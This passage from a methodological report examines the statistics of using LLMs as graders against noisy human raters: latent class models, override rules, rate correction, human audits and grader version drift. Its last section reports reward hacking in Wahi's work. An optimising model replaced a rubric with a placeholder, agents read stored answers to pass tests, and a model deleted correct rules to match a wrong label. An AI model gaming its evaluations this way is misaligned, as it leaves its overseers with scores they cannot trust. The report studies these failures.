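2. Estimate each labeller's error rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Use those error rates to work out how probable each label is for each item, so that accurate labellers count for more.
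4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Statisticians call this a latent class model, because the true class of each item is hidden.

Walter and Irwig applied a model of this kind to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs:

| Share of real cases missed | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
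|---|---|---|---|
| With the majority vote as the reference | 14% | 25% | 16% |
| According to the latent class model | 24% | 36% | 25% |

Scoring the three readers against their majority vote made all of them look more accurate than they were. When two readers miss a case, the man is classed as healthy and the third reader's correct finding counts as a false alarm. By the model's estimates, a report of thickening from reader 1 alone has about a 27% chance of being right. These figures are rough because few of the men had the condition, and the standard errors on the rates of missed cases are 11 to 17 percentage points. Walter and Irwig also note that readers 1 and 3 may have made correlated errors, which would make the estimates unreliable.

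Hui and Walter found a solution that needs only two labellers. If both label items from two populations with different base rates, their labels provide six free proportions, enough to estimate the six unknowns (four error rates and two base rates). This works only if each labeller's error rates are the same in both populations. They tested it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district, where the disease was rare, and 1,322 from a sanatorium, where it was common. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The study that supplied the sanatorium data had directly estimated these rates at 3.0% and 3.3%, using 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture.

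The equivalent for graders is to use answers from a strong and a weak model, or answers to easy and hard questions, though whatever changes the base rate is likely to change the error rates too. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was far worse at judging answers to questions it could not solve itself, so its error rates on easy and hard questions would differ.

### When labellers share errors

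Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail for graders. Suppose a team uses two LLM graders and one human rater. The rater is 90% accurate and each grader is 85% accurate. The graders learned from similar text, so they are both wrong on 7.25% of items instead of the 2.25% that independent errors would give. They then agree with each other on 84.5% of items, and each agrees with the rater on 78%. The equation above turns this into the following estimates:

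| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each grader | 85% | 92% |
| Rater | 90% | 84% |

The model treats the graders' shared errors as evidence of accuracy, so anyone who relied on it would let the worse labellers overrule the better one. Two raters who shared a misconception would likewise make a good grader look bad.

With three labellers, researchers cannot detect a false assumption from the data, because the model uses all seven free proportions and can fit perfectly anyway. Adding a fourth labeller leaves six proportions to spare for a test of fit, and researchers can then build models that allow for shared errors. However, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, reports that models with different assumptions about shared errors can all fit well and still give different sensitivities and specificities.

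A latent class model also doesn't specify what its hidden classes mean. It divides the items in the way that best explains the pattern of labels. If raters and graders all prefer long answers, the classes may partly separate long answers from short ones. The model assumes that exactly one label is true, even for an answer such as the one about the Tudors, where two are reasonable.

### How often a grader is right when it contradicts people

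If the accuracies of the grader and the rater are known, we can calculate the chance that an override is correct. Suppose half of the items are truly positive, the grader is 90% accurate and the rater 85% accurate on both positives and negatives, and their errors are independent. Then the grader is right and the rater is wrong on 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of items, and the rater is right and the grader is wrong on 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%. They disagree on 22% of items, and the grader is right on 13.5 / 22, or about 61%, of those.

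The majority vote of three such raters is right on 93.9% of items. When the grader disagrees with that majority, the grader is right only 37% of the time, so overriding the majority in every such case would add more errors than it corrects.

The 37% averages two very different cases. If the raters split two to one and the grader agrees with the minority, one rater on each side cancels out. That leaves the grader against a single rater, and the grader is right 61% of the time. If the grader disagrees with all three raters, it is right only 5% of the time. To be more likely right than three independent raters who agree and are each 85% accurate, a grader would have to be more than 99.4% accurate.

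Shared errors change these figures a great deal. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, represent them by a covariance, c. For a grader with accuracy g and a rater with accuracy r, this gives

share of items where only the grader is right = g(1 − r) − c

share of items where only the rater is right = r(1 − g) − c

If c is 0.05, these shares fall to 8.5% and 3.5%. The grader is now right in 71% of disputes, up from 61%, but overriding the rater would still raise accuracy by only 5 points, because the accuracy gap hasn't changed. There are fewer disputes because the two labellers are now more often both right or both wrong. The share of items on which both are wrong has risen from 1.5% to 6.5%.

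A misconception among the raters matters more. Suppose that it leads all three to the wrong label on 10% of the items, and that they make independent slips on the rest, so that each is still 85% accurate overall. The grader is still 90% accurate. In one version its errors have nothing to do with the raters'. In the other, it shares the misconception on six in ten of the affected items and makes fewer mistakes elsewhere. The middle three columns show how often the grader is right when it contradicts the raters:

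| Who shares errors | One rater | Two raters against one | All three raters | Items on which everyone is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | 61% | 5% | 0.03% |
| The raters | 61% | 35% | 54% | 1% |
| The raters and the grader | 70% | 56% | 54% | 6% |

If the raters' errors are independent, a unanimous panel is almost certainly right. If the raters share a misconception, a grader that contradicts a unanimous panel is right about half the time, and a grader that avoids the misconception is more likely to be right when it contradicts a unanimous panel than when it contradicts a divided one. Whether a grader should overrule three people who agree therefore depends on why they agree.

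Their labels alone won't reveal this. Raters who share the misconception agree with one another on 91% of items. From that agreement, a latent class model that assumed independence would estimate that the raters were 95% accurate and the grader 81%. Those estimates would imply that the grader is right in 18% of its disputes with a single rater, when the true figure is 61%.

The base rate also matters because it affects overrides in the two directions differently. With one rater, independent errors and 90% of answers truly correct, the grader is right only 15% of the time when it fails an answer the rater passed, but 93% of the time when it passes an answer the rater failed. Across all disagreements it is still right 61% of the time, which would be a poor guide to either kind of override.

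### Correcting a grader's average

Many researchers don't need to know which individual labels are wrong. They want to know how often a model is right, and a grader's known error rates can correct that figure. Jain and colleagues corrected for lenient graders in this way. With one grader, the calculation is

corrected rate = (grader's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

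The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. When J is small, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the corrected rate. For the typical grader in Jain and colleagues' study, J is only 0.21. If that grader accepts 94.4% of a model's feedback, the corrected rate is 92.4% using its measured sensitivity of 96%, but would be 97% if the measurement had been 95%.

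Comparing two models is riskier still, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. It is tempting to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every model. The corrected difference between two models is then

corrected difference = difference in the grader's pass rates / J

As long as J is positive, this correction enlarges the grader's measured difference between the two models but never reverses its sign. If the grader ranks the models the wrong way round because it judges one of them less accurately, the correction makes that error larger.

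Fiedler found exactly this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose correct answers are known. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with Mistral Large as one of the graders. On biology questions, the grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Biology | Maths |
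|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, a method explained below | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

On biology, Gemma was ahead, but the shared correction put it well behind, with an interval far from the true value. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

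Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. These figures gave a clear warning on biology but not on maths. On maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify using the same error rates for both models.

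### Random human audits

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, uses human labels more directly. The grader labels everything, people label a random sample, and the estimate is

human pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on everything − grader's pass rate on the sample)

For example, a grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People check a random 500 and pass 70% of them, while the grader passes 78% of the same 500. The sample seems to contain a slightly smaller share of good answers than the full set, so with λ at 1 the estimate is 70% plus the grader's 2-point difference, or 72%. PPI++, a later version, sets λ from the data. If the grader's verdicts are only weakly correlated with the human labels, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human sample alone. This is why PPI++ performed better than rate correction in Fiedler's comparison, although it still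 overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

The estimate is trustworthy whatever the grader's faults, because people label a random sample. A better grader only reduces the number of human labels needed. If its verdicts are free and unlimited, it reduces that number by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. The grader in the table of 100 answers agrees with the rater on 88% of them, but ρ is 0.60, so it reduces the number of labels needed by only 36%.

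Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, need fewer human labels because they choose more carefully which items people check. As each item arrives, their method sets the probability that a person will check it, which is higher when the human label is hard to predict and never falls below a fixed minimum. If an item had a 20% chance of being checked and a person labels it, it counts five times, to make up for similar items that nobody checked. The resulting confidence intervals are valid at every point, so researchers can watch the results and stop when the intervals are narrow enough.

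The guarantee doesn't require the graders to be unbiased or independent of one another. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

### Judging a model better than the grader

A grader saves fewer labels when the model it judges is better than it is. Suppose a model answers a share θ of questions correctly, and the grader's verdicts on those answers are right no more often than that. A "grader" that passed every answer unread would do at least as well. The best case is that all of the real grader's mistakes are correct answers that it failed. The share of labels it saves is then

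ρ² = (2θ − 1) / (2θ)

For a model that is right 90% of the time, this is 44%, and it rises with θ but never reaches 50%. So under prediction-powered inference, a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts and is no more accurate than the model it judges can't halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it grades.

Most graders will save much less, because they tend to err by passing wrong answers rather than failing right ones. The typical grader in Jain and colleagues' study would save about 6% of the labels.

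Rate correction can require more human labels than having people check a random sample of answers directly. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues had eight LLMs grade one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs of a grader and a model. They calculated how many human labels rate correction would need to match the precision of a direct check. It saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs. The largest saving, about 31%, came when a strong model, GPT-5.5, graded a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but rate correction would have needed four times as many human labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so marking every answer correct would have been nearly as accurate.

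These are best-case figures, since they exclude the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the grader's error rates. On a second benchmark, with questions about images, no grader reduced the number of labels needed.

### Human labels with errors of their own

Prediction-powered inference and Gao and colleagues' method both define the truth as what people would say. That definition suits Chatbot Arena votes, but it can't reveal a mistake that people share. If raters believe a myth and wrongly pass 5% of a model's answers, and a grader rightly fails them, both methods treat the 5-point difference as the grader's bias and remove it. Rate correction does the same if researchers measured the grader's sensitivity and specificity against those raters.

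Choi and colleagues work out what changes if people make mistakes too. If raters pass a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the incorrect ones, and a share θ is truly correct, their pass rate is

sθ + f(1 − θ)

With s at 95%, f at 10% and θ at 80%, the raters pass 78% of the answers. Researchers who know s and f can recover θ from that 78%, and they can also correct the grader's error rates if its mistakes are independent of the raters'. Choi and colleagues derive these corrections but did not test them on real raters, because their experiments used answer keys.

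A simple case shows how much the correction depends on what researchers already know. If a rater is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, with accuracy r, and errors are independent, then

grader's accuracy = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

Suppose the grader and the rater agree on 78% of answers. If the rater is 85% accurate, the grader is 90% accurate, and if the rater is 90% accurate, the grader is 85% accurate. The same data support overriding the rater in the first case and trusting the rater in the second, which is the same problem as with the two labellers. Estimating the rater's accuracy, r, requires adjudicated examples or repeated labels, which have the difficulties described in earlier sections.

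Shared errors distort the result as well. Subtil and colleagues show that, without any correction, independent mistakes in the reference can only lower a useful test's apparent sensitivity or leave it unchanged. Shared mistakes raise it. If the 90% grader and the 85% rater are both wrong on 3.5% of answers, instead of the 1.5% expected from independent errors, they agree on 82%, and the formula that corrects for human error estimates the grader's accuracy at 96% instead of 90%.

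### Agreement with a true score

For numerical marks, classical test theory offers another way to allow for noisy raters. It treats each mark as a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average that an essay would get from endlessly many raters of the same kind. Essay-scoring researchers can then estimate how close a grader comes to the true score instead of to one rater's mark. One measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), is

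PRMSE = 1 − (M − σ²) / (V − σ²)

M is the average squared difference between the grader's marks and a rater's, V is the variance of the rater's marks, and σ² is the variance of the rater's random error. If two people mark the same essays, half the average squared difference between their marks is an estimate of σ².

Suppose M is 0.5, V is 1.0 and σ² is 0.4. The grader accounts for half of the variance in the rater's marks, but the rater's own noise contributes 0.4 of the 0.5 in M. The grader's average squared distance from the true score is therefore 0.1, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.1/0.6, or 0.83. A single rater's average squared distance from the true score is 0.4, so the grader's mark is the better estimate of what raters in general would give.

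That supports overriding one rater when the aim is to capture the group's typical judgement, but not the whole group, because the raters' shared biases are part of the true score.

PRMSE also depends on the essays. If their true scores had a variance of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the same grader with the same errors would have a PRMSE of 0.5. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how strongly a statistic can depend on the answers being graded. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so he knew which points each one contained. KR-20, a common measure of whether the items on a test give consistent results, was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A grader that made no mistakes would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so the value of 0.52 is not evidence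 against this grader.

In Zhu's simulations, a grader that got 4.7% of the points wrong could have a KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Two other statistics that need no correct labels were just as misleading about how accurately the grader passed and failed answers. For a grader that made no errors, one ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 and the other from 0.75 to 0.85.

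Zhu advises calculating any such statistic on the correct labels too, where they exist, and reporting how much the answers vary. The correct labels also showed that the grader credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but overlooked only 0.1% of the points they contained, a difference that none of the three statistics could show.

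## Override rules in working systems

### Essay scoring at ETS

Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used e-rater differently on different admissions tests. On the GMAT, a test for business schools, e-rater replaced one of each essay's two human markers. If its score differed from the human's by more than one point on the six-point scale, a second person marked the essay.

ETS was more cautious with the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. One person marked each essay, and ETS used e-rater's score only to decide whether a second person should mark it too. If the human score and e-rater's score were within about half a point of each other, the human score stood. Otherwise, a second person marked the essay, and the final score came from the two human scores.

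In 2017, ETS researchers argued for counting e-rater's score as well as the human rater's, and guides for GRE test-takers have since described a rule that does this. If the two scores closely agree, the test-taker receives their average. If they don't, a second person marks the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.

Under this rule, e-rater loses its influence when it disagrees strongly with the marker, which is the opposite of an override. Suppose the limit is half a point and the marker gives an essay a 4. An e-rater score of 4.4 raises the result to 4.2. An e-rater score of 5.5 sends the essay to a second marker, and if that marker also gives a 4, the result is 4. The rule protects students from one marker's slip and from e-rater's mistakes on unusual essays. It is unlikely to correct a bias that the markers share, because the second marker had the same training as the first.

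The evidence for using e-rater at all is mostly its agreement with human markers. David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of ETS published acceptance thresholds in 2012:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa between automated and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Correlation between automated and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Shortfall from the agreement between two people | No more than 0.10 |
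| Difference between the average automated and human scores | No more than 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same difference within any subgroup of test-takers | No more than 0.10 standard deviations |

A correlation of 0.70 means that the two sets of scores share about half their variance (0.70² = 0.49). The subgroup threshold can show that a program marks some groups, such as speakers of one language, more harshly than people do, but a program that shared the markers' bias would pass. Williamson and his colleagues also asked how automated scores relate to independent measures, such as results on other parts of a test. This comparison is closer to the evidence Cronbach and Meehl wanted, because the independent measures don't come from the people who marked the essays. Essay-scoring researchers have since added a measure of agreement with the true score, which allows for noise in the human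 marks.

### Accepting a label when the grader is confident

Another kind of rule depends on the grader's confidence. The grader gives a probability for each possible label, and the most probable label stands if its probability reaches a threshold. A person labels the remaining items.

Such a rule can help even if the grader is less accurate than the rater overall. Suppose a grader is confident about 60 of 100 items and unsure about the other 40. Rater A is equally accurate on both groups, while rater B finds the same items easy as the grader does:

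| | Grader's accuracy | Rater A's accuracy | Rater B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader confident (60 items) | 97% | 90% | 98% |
| Grader unsure (40 items) | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| All items | 86% | 90% | 90% |
| Grader's label if confident, rater's if not | | 94% | 89% |

The rule corrects many of rater A's mistakes but slightly worsens the labels from rater B, who is more accurate than the grader even on items where the grader is confident.

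Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this kind of rule on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. The researchers also gave human raters help from an AI. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its label, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence.

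*JEV-as-a-Judge* gives the details of a similar rule, but with a stronger grader in the place of the person. JEV compares two responses in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the higher average reaches the threshold, its verdict is final. If not, GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict. The researchers tested the rule on pairs that they had not used to set the threshold:

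| Pairs | Threshold | Settled by JEV | JEV alone | With the rule | GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.90 | 75% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| JudgeBench | 0.90 | 35% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| PPE, live test | 0.95 | 32% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| JudgeBench, new pairs, live test | 0.99 | 11% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Every row uses the benchmark's own labels as the reference. PPE contains answers to questions in areas such as maths and coding, and its labels come from automatic correctness checks. RewardBench's labels come from mixed sources, so some apparent mistakes there may be errors in the labels.

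JEV resembles the grader, and GPT-6 resembles rater B. On the 3,744 items across three benchmarks where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106 items, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. The rule's main benefit was its lower cost. On the RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs in the first two rows, it cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for everything.

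Errors that both graders make get through at any threshold. JEV reported complete confidence on 2,332 items and was right on 97.8% of them. On all but two of these items, JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong, so sending them to GPT-6 would have corrected at most two of the roughly 50 errors. A human rater might have caught some, but the study did not include one.

The choice of threshold needs care because the samples used to set it are small. The researchers took about 100 labelled pairs from each new workload and recorded whether the rule did better than GPT-6 (d = 1), worse (d = −1) or equally well (d = 0) on each pair. They would accept a loss of up to two percentage points, and required

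d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where d̄ is the average of d, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of pairs. The left-hand side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy. On PPE, a threshold of 0.90 lost exactly two points in the sample, but the pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3, so they chose 0.95. In simulations, requiring only that the average loss stay within two points led to a larger loss on other pairs 40% to 50% of the time. The stricter requirement reduced this to about 5%.

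A grader's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy when something misleads it. JEV's error rate on confident verdicts rose from 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate to 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. On general chatbot responses with no reference text, JEV agreed with only 53.5% of human labels, close to chance, although its average confidence was 0.91. GPT-5.4 did little better and was even more confident. A developer who set the confidence threshold on maths problems and then applied it to such responses would have accepted many arbitrary labels.

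### LLMs in the place of the standard

A grader's labels sometimes become the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a benchmark for rating code quality. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of code and resolved their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores on a five-point scale were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39 directories.

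Anyone who tests a grader on this benchmark is therefore mostly measuring agreement with another model. Wahi acknowledges this and says the alternative was no benchmark. The tuning used the same 15 directories that produced the 0.3 figure, so the model's error on the other 39 may well be larger.

LLMs can also help human raters validate a grader. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained models to describe odd behaviours the models had picked up in training, such as switching to French after a hidden cue. LLM graders decided whether each description was right. To validate the graders, the first author, three volunteers and two LLMs (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) judged descriptions without seeing the graders' verdicts or knowing which method had produced each description.

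The researchers then used the raters' votes to correct the paper's results, giving an LLM's vote the same weight as a person's. These are the estimated shares of descriptions that named a made-up behaviour:

| Whose labels | Existing method | New method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graders | 59% | 29% | 51% |
| All six raters | 59% | 35% | 41% |
| The two LLM raters | 60% | 37% | 38% |
| The three volunteers | 51% | 40% | 22% |

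The new method does better in every row, but the size of its advantage depends on the rater. The paper's claim that it "roughly halves" the rate is true only of the graders' own labels. The volunteers found the smallest difference. Their figures are rough because they labelled only part of the sample, but they are the only raters in the table who were neither LLMs nor involved in the study.

When judging whether a description matched the true behaviour, the author and the two LLM raters agreed more closely with one another (kappas of 0.64 to 0.66) than with the grader (0.41 to 0.61). Kutsyk and Zieliński conclude that the grader's remaining errors are systematic. That is plausible, but the two LLM raters may also share errors with each other.

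### When a new version replaces the grader

Evidence for an override applies to the grader that researchers tested. Developers regularly replace their graders with newer or larger models, usually assuming that the new one is at least as good. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this assumption on four datasets by comparing four sizes of Qwen3 with one another and doing the same for four successive releases of MiniMax's M2.

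Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a reliable gain. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 with the next size up, which raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one dataset. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% versus 77.9%). No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points.

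Two versions of a grader can have the same overall accuracy but be wrong about different items, so evidence about how one version handles disputed items doesn't apply to the other. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one dataset when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the answers.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked at what changes when a new version arrives. They had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Their description of a grader is

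score = g(w·z + b)

The vector z holds the grader's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and w holds the weight it gives each one. The offset b makes the grader harsher or more lenient overall, and the function g turns the total into a mark. If only b changes, a fixed adjustment can correct the scores. If w changes, some proposals change order in a way that can't be predicted by adjusting the old scores, so everything needs scoring again. If g becomes flat, good and bad proposals get the same mark, and nobody should use the new grader for that task.

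| Upgrade | Change in average score (in standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 harsher (possibly no change) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The average is most misleading for Mistral, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Only the final score had stopped distinguishing them, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly fixed this. On code reviews, the same upgrade made the grader more lenient, but it still distinguished good work from bad.

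Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version of a grader with about 200 calls on proposals of known quality before anyone relies on it. The check tests whether the scores have bunched together, whether the proposals' order has changed more than it does when the same version scores them twice, and whether the average has moved. They settled its thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the check gave the matching diagnosis on two later upgrades. A developer would still need to choose typical examples, because the new Gemma looked 0.30 standard deviations harsher on the specially built ones, nearly three times the shift on ordinary proposals.

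Sometimes the old grader becomes unavailable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, had every grader re-score 12 fixed essays during data collection to catch unannounced changes. One provider withdrew access to its grader after the Portuguese essays and before the English ones. The researchers had ruled out a substitute in advance, so they have no English marks from that grader.

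### When the same grader gives different verdicts

A grader's results can change even when the model name and prompt stay the same. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to test whether a grader could predict from part of a worked arithmetic solution whether its answer would be right. The grader twice failed the stability requirement they had set in advance, so they never got to their original question.

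In the first attempt, the grader judged four solutions to each problem and then judged some of them again soon afterwards. The rank correlation between the two orders had to be at least 0.90 but was 0.40. This standard was demanding because swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers the correlation to 0.80. In the second attempt, a grader ranked ten candidates and received exactly the same request the next day. The answers had to agree 99% of the time but agreed only 78% of the time. All the requests arrived correctly, and the model details reported by the provider had not changed.

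In a follow-up, repeated requests agreed 80.5% of the time on the same day and 80.0% across days, so the passage of a day was not the problem. The likely cause is that providers process requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic, which is enough to reverse two options that are almost tied. Four providers had similar problems, with typical agreement between 74% and 88%. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server, with software designed to avoid the batch effect. This helped only while the server was quiet, and heavy use raised disagreement more than eightfold.

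These rates would exaggerate the problem for most graders, because many of the candidates were practically tied and a single swap anywhere in a list of ten counted as a mismatch. JEV, which had a simpler task, changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests. When 100 of its four-way choices were repeated four days later, 99 were the same.

The main concern with an override rule is items on which the grader's verdict changes between runs. If a grader passes a borderline essay in one run and fails it in the next, letting it overrule the human marker leaves the result to chance. Running the grader several times and ignoring it when its verdicts differ would prevent this, but would not catch a wrong verdict that the grader repeats every time.

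### When the graded system changes

Even a perfectly stable grader can become less reliable when the work it grades changes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested three LLM graders on AI agents' attempts to fix 250 real software faults, using whether each fix passed the project's tests as the reference. Li compared 20 pairs of older and newer agents using each of the three graders, for a total of 60 comparisons between a grader and the tests.

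The graders accepted more of the failed fixes when a more capable agent had written them, possibly because a better agent's failures look more like correct work. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, a change in the grader's error rates detectably distorted the difference between the two agents. In eight, the grader's verdicts indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a grader accepts 70% of correct fixes and 20% of failed ones from the old agent. The new agent's failed fixes are more convincing, and the grader accepts 26% of them:

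| | Old agent | New agent | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes that are correct | 48% | 50% | 2 points |
| Fixes the grader accepts | 44% | 48% | 4 points |
| Estimate corrected with the old error rates | 48% | 56% | 8 points |

The correction increases the error, as it did in Fiedler's comparison of two models. Dividing by the old Youden's J, here 0.5, doubles the three points that came from the change in the grader's error rates. In Li's data, reusing old error rates raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, though part of that increase may be sampling noise.

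Re-scoring a fixed set of old answers would not detect the problem, because it shows whether the grader has changed, and here it hasn't. Someone has to label a sample of the new agent's work. Li found that graders saved little of this labelling when the aim was to compare two agents. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the graders' verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

The tests in Li's study are not perfect either, and people have not yet independently reviewed the disputed fixes. Human raters may have the same weakness. Li cites an earlier finding that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. If the rater's judgement gets worse too, the old evidence no longer shows whether to trust the rater or the grader.

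### Training against a grader

The risk is greater when developers use a grader's scores to improve the system it grades. The system then tends to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it overrates. Researchers had already seen this with reward models, the automated scorers used in training. After enough training, the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

Wahi reports several failures from months of using LLMs to rewrite other models' prompts. In one, the optimising model was supposed to bring a code grader's marks closer to human marks, but it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then produced text without any marks, and the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. Since most human marks were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

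In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored copies of the answers, although their real success rate was 68%. The optimising model deleted correct compliance rules so that its output would match a wrong label in the reference. It exploited whatever was weakest, whether the LLM grader, the software or the human labels.

Training against a grader doesn't always cause detectable harm. Zhang and Yang revised proposals in response to a grader's scores for six rounds, with no memory carried over between rounds. They found no sign of a moderate or large gain specific to that grader. A system with a memory, or one that trains for thousands of rounds, would have more opportunity to learn the grader's biases.

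Wahi now lets the LLM grader advise on changes but not decide them. A proposed change must first pass fixed mechanical checks, which the grader cannot override, and then get the grader's approval. The system then applies the change and reverses it if the share of cases passed falls.

Wahi also plants cases that a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is evidence that it cheated. These precautions come from one developer's experience with sets of 9 to 100 cases, and he reports that they did not prevent every failure. They also do little about errors in the reference labels. If the label on a contract clause is wrong, a change that makes the system agree with it still raises the score, and only someone who rereads the clause will notice the error.
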